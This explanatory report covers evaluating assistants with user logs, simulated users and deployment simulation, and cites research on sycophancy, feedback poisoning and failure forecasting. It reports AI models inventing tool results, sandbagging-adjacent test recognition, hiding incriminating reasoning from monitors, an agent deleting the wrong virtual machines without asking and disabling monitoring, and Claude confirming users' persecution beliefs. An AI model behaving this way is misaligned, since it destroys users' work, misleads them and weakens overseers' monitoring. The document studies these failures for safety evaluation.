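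Giving the filter written principles didn't make it reliably better. Principles can even cause the problem when a model uses them to set the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for marking schemes that promote good qualities such as empathy. The scheme for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such schemes, one at a time, and on schemes that favoured the opposite quality. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% with the original schemes and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had mixed results. Written principles are still worth having, but developers should write them to clearly rank a correct objection above pleasant agreement, and test them on cases where the user is wrong before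 training on them.

### Slower signals

Waiting to see whether users regret a choice works well when they find out how it turned out. A traveller will learn that a booking failed, and a buyer will notice that a television is unsuitable. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome and showing it to the judge. Their shopping assistant also improved on general tests it hadn't trained for. Its average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score of the version trained on immediate judgements fell to 0.43.

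This approach is promising for products and bookings, where the facts are in a database. It is much less promising for advice on whether to leave a partner, because no simulator can reliably predict the outcome. Relying on regret also misses the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs and were still pleased with them.

Return visits are a worse signal than regret. People come back to an assistant because it is useful, but also because they depend on it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who compulsively consulted Claude before almost every decision. Users' "love" reactions to Meta's chatbot also predicted return visits, and training on those reactions made the chatbot say goodbye far more often.

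### Limits on the weight of approval

A developer can also keep user approval as a small part of the reward. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted approval gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total, flattery scores higher when

0.6*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is above 25%. A limit of 20% would be safe here. But for a user who approves only of flattery, with approval scores of 0 and 1, the threshold is about 17%, so the same limit fails the person who most needs it. Developers should therefore set the limit by testing simulated users who want bad advice, not by averaging over everyone.

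The limit also depends on a main reward that penalises flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. Picking by its scores did not much change how often the answers did so. Adding even a little user approval to a neutral reward like this could make such answers more common.

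Complaints seem safer than praise as a training signal because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Complaints still need checking, since people also complain about justified refusals and unwelcome facts. For personal advice, where what users approve of differs most from what helps them, leaving approval out of the reward would be sensible.

### Coordinated feedback

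All these remedies are harder to apply when users rate answers dishonestly. In feedback poisoning, people deliberately reward or punish answers to change how a model behaves towards everyone. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason not to trust user ratings, and warn that feedback could train a model to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile. Ordinary tests would probably miss that, as they missed the model that encouraged 2% of its users.

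Ratings on rare subjects are the most vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose a company collects 100,000 honest ratings, 50 of which concern a small political party, and a group adds 200 dishonest ratings about that party. The group has supplied only 0.2% of all ratings but 80% of those on the party.

Developers can limit how much each account's ratings count, look for sudden bursts of similar ratings, and have trusted annotators judge a sample of the same answers. They should also keep earlier versions of the model so they can revert to them. But a limit per account does little against someone with many accounts, and a burst of similar ratings may be honest, since thousands of people may dislike the same change on the same day. A company that retrains its model every five hours has little time to tell whether they are coordinating.

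## Tests built from real conversations and simulated users

A developer who wants to catch a bad update before release needs tests that resemble real use, and logged conversations can supply them. Turning a log into a test takes four steps:

1. Select conversations that are suitable for testing.
2. Cut each one just before an answer, so that everything up to the user's latest message becomes the prompt.
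3. Have the new model write its own answer.
4. Grade that answer, usually with an LLM judge.

The prompts never change, so a developer can repeat the test after every update and compare the results.

### WildBench and Arena-Hard

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 tasks selected from WildChat. They dropped very short and very long requests, conversations with more than five exchanges, toxic conversations, near-duplicates and non-English text. They kept only the last conversation from each device, which stops heavy users from dominating the test. Three models then rated each task's difficulty, and the team removed tasks that all three rated easy. Finally, human reviewers removed requests that made no sense.

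The mix of subjects still resembles WildChat's, but the test has no easy questions or long conversations, so it is a poor guide to how a model handles ordinary use.

An LLM judge either gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 or compares it with answers from three fixed models. In the comparisons, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer, because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. The judge also gets a checklist of five to ten questions about the task, such as whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. The scores' correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.925 with checklists and 0.905 without them. These correlations are based on only 14 models, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

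Arena-Hard's 500 single-turn requests come from Chatbot Arena, and more than 57% of them are about coding. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes the original version, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Version 2 also draws on WildChat, according to LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*.

Neither WildBench nor Arena-Hard is much use for comparing the strongest models of late 2026. In mid-2026, LLM Stats' *Wild Bench* listed only eight models. Mistral Large 3 and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model tied for first with 68.5%, less than two points ahead of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the test barely separates them. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for running many benchmarks, still includes WildBench, but its documentation now points to a "Maintenance Mode Policy". The best models in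 the Stanford AIMS Lab's Arena-Hard results date from 2024.

Fixed opponents cause part of the problem. If one model beats the 2023 version of GPT-4 on 97% of Arena-Hard's requests and another on 98%, the difference is five requests. Live voting has no fixed opponent, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joining one of its rankings in October. WildBench's method is still sound, but a developer should apply it to recent conversations and compare new models with other recent models.

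### The user's wishes as a marking scheme

Models write WildBench's checklists after reading the request. In WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues instead based the checklist on preferences the user expressed in follow-up messages. The judge used a summary of those preferences to compare two new answers to the earlier request. The models that wrote the answers never saw the follow-ups.

Suppose two new models answer the request for an email about Thursday's review. Draft A is warm and detailed, with a paragraph on the budget. Draft B is three formal sentences about the new date. A judge without a checklist might well choose A, which looks more helpful. This table shows how the drafts do on a checklist:

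| Question | Source | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it move Thursday's review to next week? | request | yes | yes |
| Does it address a teammate? | request | yes | yes |
| Is the tone formal? | follow-up | no | yes |
| Does it leave out the budget? | follow-up | no | yes |

The questions from the request don't separate the drafts, while those from the follow-up clearly favour B.

The same thing happened with WildFeedback's own pairs, where GPT-4o often chose the answer written without the user's preferences until it was given the checklist. This shows that the judge can follow a checklist, but it doesn't show that users would have agreed, because the same summary of their preferences guided both the writing and the grading.

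Comparing GPT-4o's judgements with people's is more informative. Six expert annotators used the checklists to grade answers in 200 conversations, with at least two annotators per conversation. GPT-4o agreed with them 57.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other 63.3% of the time. The kappas were 0.37 and 0.44, which imply that about a third of judgements would match by chance. GPT-4o agrees with a person nearly as often as a second person does, but even people using the same checklist often disagree about which answer is better. A developer can average over hundreds of such judgements but shouldn't rely on any single one.

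A checklist made from complaints also covers only what was wrong with the old answer. If draft B moved Tuesday's review by mistake, neither question from the follow-up would catch it. Shi and colleagues told the judge not to limit itself to the checklist, so it could still catch such errors.

### When the user has to reply

In a logged conversation, the user can't respond to a new model's answers. If the new model's first draft is already short and formal, the user in the log still asks for a more formal draft that leaves out the budget. Replaying that message would test how the model handles a confusing complaint, not how the conversation would have gone. A fixed log can therefore test individual answers at any point in a conversation, but not a whole conversation shaped by the new model.

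To test whole conversations, researchers give a user simulator a goal, such as changing a flight, and let it write messages until it ends the conversation. The results apply to real use only if the simulator reveals information, reacts to mistakes and gives up roughly as people do. If it also rates the conversation, it has to use the same standards as people.

Training a model as an assistant doesn't prepare it well to play the user. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open models answer a question and then continue under the label that marks a user's message. On maths problems, when the models always chose the most probable next word, most of them almost never wrote a plausible user reaction, and often repeated the question instead. With more randomness in word choice, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a plausible reaction 22% of the time. Larger models in the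 same family solved far more of the problems but weren't consistently better at writing the next user message.

Shekkizhar and colleagues present this as a probe of what models have learned, not as a test of simulators, which are explicitly told to play a user. Their definition of a plausible reaction is also strict. It excludes new requests, so it would reject the question about 15% of 240 that the real user in the email conversation went on to ask.

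### Training a model to write like a user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Microsoft researchers Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a user simulator from about 344,000 real English conversations in WildChat. They had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal in general terms, then trained UserLM-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given the goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned to predict when the user would stop writing.

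They compared it with GPT-4o playing the user. The first four rows are percentages or scores out of 100. The last row is the score that GPT-4o, this time as the assistant, achieved on maths and coding tasks with each simulator:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3 | 80.2 |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer | 38.9 | 94.0 |
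| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0 | 94.7 |
| Predicts where real conversations end | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Assistant's score on the tasks | 74.6 | 57.4 |

Real users' messages scored 90.2 with the detector, so UserLM-8B comes fairly close to human style. Naous and colleagues conclude that 57.4% is a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance, but the table doesn't support this because no people attempted the tasks. UserLM-8B also passed on less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did, and by the researchers' measure it added new demands, such as a particular function name, 44% of the time. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect missing or changed instructions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but the experiment can't show whether they do so as often.

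### Simulated users compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the missing comparison between real and simulated users in customer service. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent has to change bookings or orders in a database while following company rules. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent in every conversation.

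The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulators. It also did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than with people. These models supplied all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back, which made the agent's job easier.

To measure realism, Zhou and colleagues compared how often people and simulators did various things. If people do something at a rate *H* and a simulator at a rate *M*, the similarity is

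100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Equal rates give 100. The table applies the formula to four of the published rates for GPT-4o, in percent of messages:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 29.0 | 1.0 | 7 |
| polite | 15.3 | 49.0 | 48 |
| expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 | 67 |
| switches to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 | 61 |

An overall index averages four groups of such similarities with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the simulated users' ratings match those from conversations with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7. GPT-4o scored 71.2. UserLM-8B sounds human in general chat but scored 62.0, partly because it had trouble following the detailed instructions and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service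 agent.

This index compares averages, so even a high score wouldn't prove that a simulator is realistic. If a tenth of real customers are furious throughout and the rest are calm, a simulator whose customers are all mildly annoyed for a tenth of each conversation could match the overall rate without ever testing the agent on a furious customer.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its behavior became more like people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's rating of how human-like the agent was exceeded people's by 55% of the length of the scale.

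The participants were also role-playing, because they had instructions and no real flight to change. People with money at stake might be more persistent or angrier, so the true gap could be larger.

### Which users a simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator alone can change a result. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference that could look like real progress if it appeared between two agents.

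They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those GPT-4o failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so its average with simulated customers was 50%. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English. With Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, and only 33.4% among those aged 55 or over, a group of just 22 people. A developer who relied on the simulated average would miss this gap. The differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

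Matching averages can also hide errors that cancel out. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Selecting tasks by their simulated results explains some of that difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, and selection explains much less of that difference.

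Models sometimes do better with people than with simulated users. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models in conversations with simulated users, on tasks that ranged from booking travel to guessing what the user was thinking of. A language model wrote the user's messages, and fixed rules tracked progress. In the guessing game, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people, which corresponds to 25 and 32 wins in the 41 test games. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints.

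Simulators made customer service tasks too easy and guessing tasks too hard, so developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. They have to compare a simulator with people on the kind of task they want to test.

### Choosing between logs, simulators and people

A fixed log is the right choice for comparing versions of a model on single answers, such as checking whether its first draft of a work email has become too chatty. Every version receives the same user messages, so any difference between versions comes from the models or the judge. The test is also quick and cheap. A WildBench run that scores answers individually took about ten minutes and cost $5.

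A simulated user is better than a recorded conversation when the model's answers change what happens next, for example when the model has to ask for a missing order number or recover from a mistake. Simulators work best on tasks where a program can check the outcome, and they let developers try thousands of conversations without inconveniencing real customers. Developers should run several simulators and be suspicious of any result that depends on one of them.

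Only tests with real people can show whether users are satisfied, whether a particular group gets worse service, or whether an expert would trust the answer. Live tests are slower and harder to repeat than simulated ones, and they expose users to the new model's faults. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. If the agents' ranking changes when people replace the simulators, the developer should trust the ranking from people, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

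## Replaying and searching logs to find a model's failures

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by taking a random sample of recent conversations, having the model write the next answer in each one, and counting the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. WildBench and Arena-Hard can't provide this estimate because they use difficult requests, which make them suited to showing which of two models is better.

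### How a deployment simulation works

The logged conversations come from recent use of the current model, and a program first removes account links and personal details from them. Once the candidate model, the one awaiting release, has written its answers, three steps follow:

1. Have a program search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
2. Have an LLM judge count the failures of each known kind. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
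3. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare.

In the email conversation, the simulation might keep everything up to and including "more formal, and leave out the budget". The candidate model would then write the second draft, with the old model's chatty first draft still in the history.

The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly misleading or unhelpful behaviours, such as inventing a tool's results or promising to keep working in the background.

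Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI train on their data. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts may not hold for those.

### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers registered them before seeing the real failure rates, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered the final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They looked at the real rates the next day.

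OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. The real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the percentages but not the small number of cases behind them.

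Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16. The usual test missed six of the 13 cases. Three of those misses concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the usual test seven. The simulation is probably better at predicting the direction of change, but 13 cases are too few to tell by how much.

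The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. This table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst, in failures per 100,000 answers:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
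| encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| using the web browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It did not predict the rise in answers that encourage emotional dependence, and its forecast for calculator use was 21 times too low. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

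Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 predicted failure rates about as well overall as the simulation did. This assumption gave a better estimate in nine of the 20 categories, and the main statistical test found no advantage for the simulation. The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them before the release.

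### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real failure rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. They suspect that their software for generating answers differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

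Taking the openings from an older model's conversations mattered less. GPT-5.4's failure rates on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations differed from its rates on openings from its own by at most a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for models as similar as these two, but if a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask for things that no old conversation contains.

User behaviour also changes while a model is in service. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions. Still, a developer should probably use the most recent conversations available, and Williams and colleagues think they should have done so.

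### Whether models recognise the test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they may then behave better. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and decide whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99–100% of those from traditional tests. Many traditional tests have obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

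The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for passages about how someone might monitor or grade it. They found these in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of conversations in the traditional tests.

The difference is large enough to show that replayed conversations look more natural to a model than traditional tests do. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations in this experiment, and a new model might detect that the earlier answers aren't in its own style.

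### A failure nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and had no test for it before the release. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release and had a program look for new problems in the answers, and the program found the habit.

The discovery of calculator hacking shows what random conversations can reveal, but it is a single case of a fairly common behaviour. A similar search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the search notices every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, any new kind is probably rarer than 3 in 100,000. The main evidence for that assumption is that this kind of search found calculator hacking.

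### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 answers will contain about 10 failures, though chance might make it 7 or 14. A developer who finds 10 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between roughly 5 and 18 per 100,000. Even if the next model fails 20 times in a sample of the same size, its true rate may be no higher, because two models with equal rates would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

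With even rarer failures, the sample may not contain any. If each answer fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A sample of 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure when the failure rate *p* is about 3 in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures in that time.

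Rare failures are easier to find if risky conversations are sampled more heavily and the estimate is corrected for this afterwards. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and 90% of the failures come from the 1% of conversations that look risky. A random sample of 500,000 answers would probably contain no failures, while the same number from the risky 1% would contain about 45. The failure rate in that group is then 90 per million, and multiplying by 1% gives 0.9 per million for all conversations. This is close to the true rate of 1 per million, but the sample provides no information about failures in conversations that looked safe. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling this way in future simulations, along with separate tests for catastrophic failures.

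When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a sample contains 10 real failures, and the judge finds them all but also flags 50 good answers by mistake, so the developer counts 60 failures. If the next model fails twice as often, the count rises only to 70, and a doubling looks like a 17% increase. A forecast of the failure rate can also match the rate measured after release even if both are wrong, because the same judge produced both.

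### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and online services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the results of the commands. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and online services in read-only mode. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these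 aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now reports such simulations when it releases a model. In the simulation for the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the series, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its own staff used the model. In one case, an employee allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

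The agreement between the simulation and real use is encouraging. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. That weakens one of the method's main advantages, that others can hold a developer to its forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge may have missed some of Astra's failures if it relied on the chain of thought, as it did for GPT-5.6, because Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating details there. But Astra also respected security limits better in OpenAI's other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

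### WildChat as a substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, but anyone can download WildChat. To test whether WildChat could be used instead, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of ChatGPT's failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have fewer failures of a given kind, they were right 63.9% of the time.

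That is better than one might expect from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two or three years earlier, but it is still a rough guide, especially for choosing between models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Given openings from WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed its calculator habit about as often as it had in ChatGPT, even though people wrote those messages before the habit existed. But a single forecast could be far off. For 95% of forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the forecast, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000.

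WildChat was least useful for failures that involve tools or long tasks, such as lying about a tool's results. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six. The weakness is still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

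Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the same eight categories only from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was largest for answers that conceal uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, since a judge who sees only a confident answer can't know that the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use a public log to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour in the answers. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

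The agreement is striking because the prompts are so different, and some of the WildChat prompts are just greetings. Perhaps ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer the less exciting explanation that both tests mainly measure common faults such as made-up facts. Their judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

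Other companies' users may differ more from WildChat's users than ChatGPT users do. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude's usage through summaries, the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Other companies would have to compare WildChat with their own traffic, as OpenAI did, before outsiders could rely on WildChat to estimate failure rates for those companies' models.

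### Searching for conversations that went badly

Some failures are hard to spot in an answer and become obvious only when the user reacts. In one ChatGPT conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The model didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted entire rows. A judge who read only the code might have found nothing wrong with it, but the user ran it and reported that all the data had gone.

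*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used such reactions to search ChatGPT's logs for failures. LLM judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether something the model did could have caused this. A program grouped the problems they found. The judges didn't need a list of known failures to notice, for example, that a model had ended eight answers in a row with the same offer to do more, which would be harmless once but had annoyed the user.

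Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't say how common violations were in either group, which affects how useful it is to search for them this way. Suppose the mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and violations occur in 2% of these and 1% of the rest. Searching only the conversations where the mood worsened would find 200 violations and miss 900. A developer could learn about new problems this way, but couldn't use the results to estimate how common they are.

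On a test set labeled by experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older, less capable o3 and o1 models. It was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and at rating how serious the problems were. Developers may therefore find new problems by searching the same log again with a newer model.

Sheahan used mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a reward. This avoids training the model to keep users happy above all else. But the search will miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery or agreement with a false belief.

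### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues searched for potentially harmful conversations without relying on users' reactions. Their study of user ratings found that people often like such conversations. They use "disempowerment" to mean the harm these conversations can do to people's beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded those with no realistic risk, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of harm. The researchers then used Clio to summarise groups of similar conversations.

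Anthropic reported a severe potential for users to form false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, to hand moral judgements to Claude in 1 in 2,100, and to hand over personal decisions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each type were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

These ratings describe the risk of harm, and the log rarely shows whether harm followed. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. The true figures are probably higher, since many people won't come back to tell Claude that its advice went wrong.

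The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a random sample will contain few of the conversations in which people are most likely to be harmed, and it helps developers to examine personal topics separately.

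The false beliefs seldom came from Claude, which more often agreed with something the user already suspected. In one group of conversations, users said they were being watched or persecuted, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built more elaborate theories on its answers. Conversations with potential for false beliefs usually got worse as they went on. Deployment simulation replaces only one answer, so it can test whether a new model would challenge the theory at that point, but not whether it would have encouraged the theory in the first place.

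The classifiers were useful but imprecise. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority also flagged some who did the opposite and told Claude to call them "Master".

Disempowerment may be increasing. In user-rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics doesn't fully explain the trend. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, and the group of people sending ratings may have changed. Users also have fewer simple mistakes to report as models make fewer of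 them, which would make other problems a larger share of rated conversations.

Deployment simulation could help separate these explanations. If Anthropic gave the same openings to models from before and after May 2025, any difference in their answers would come from the models, not a change in users. The study didn't include this comparison.
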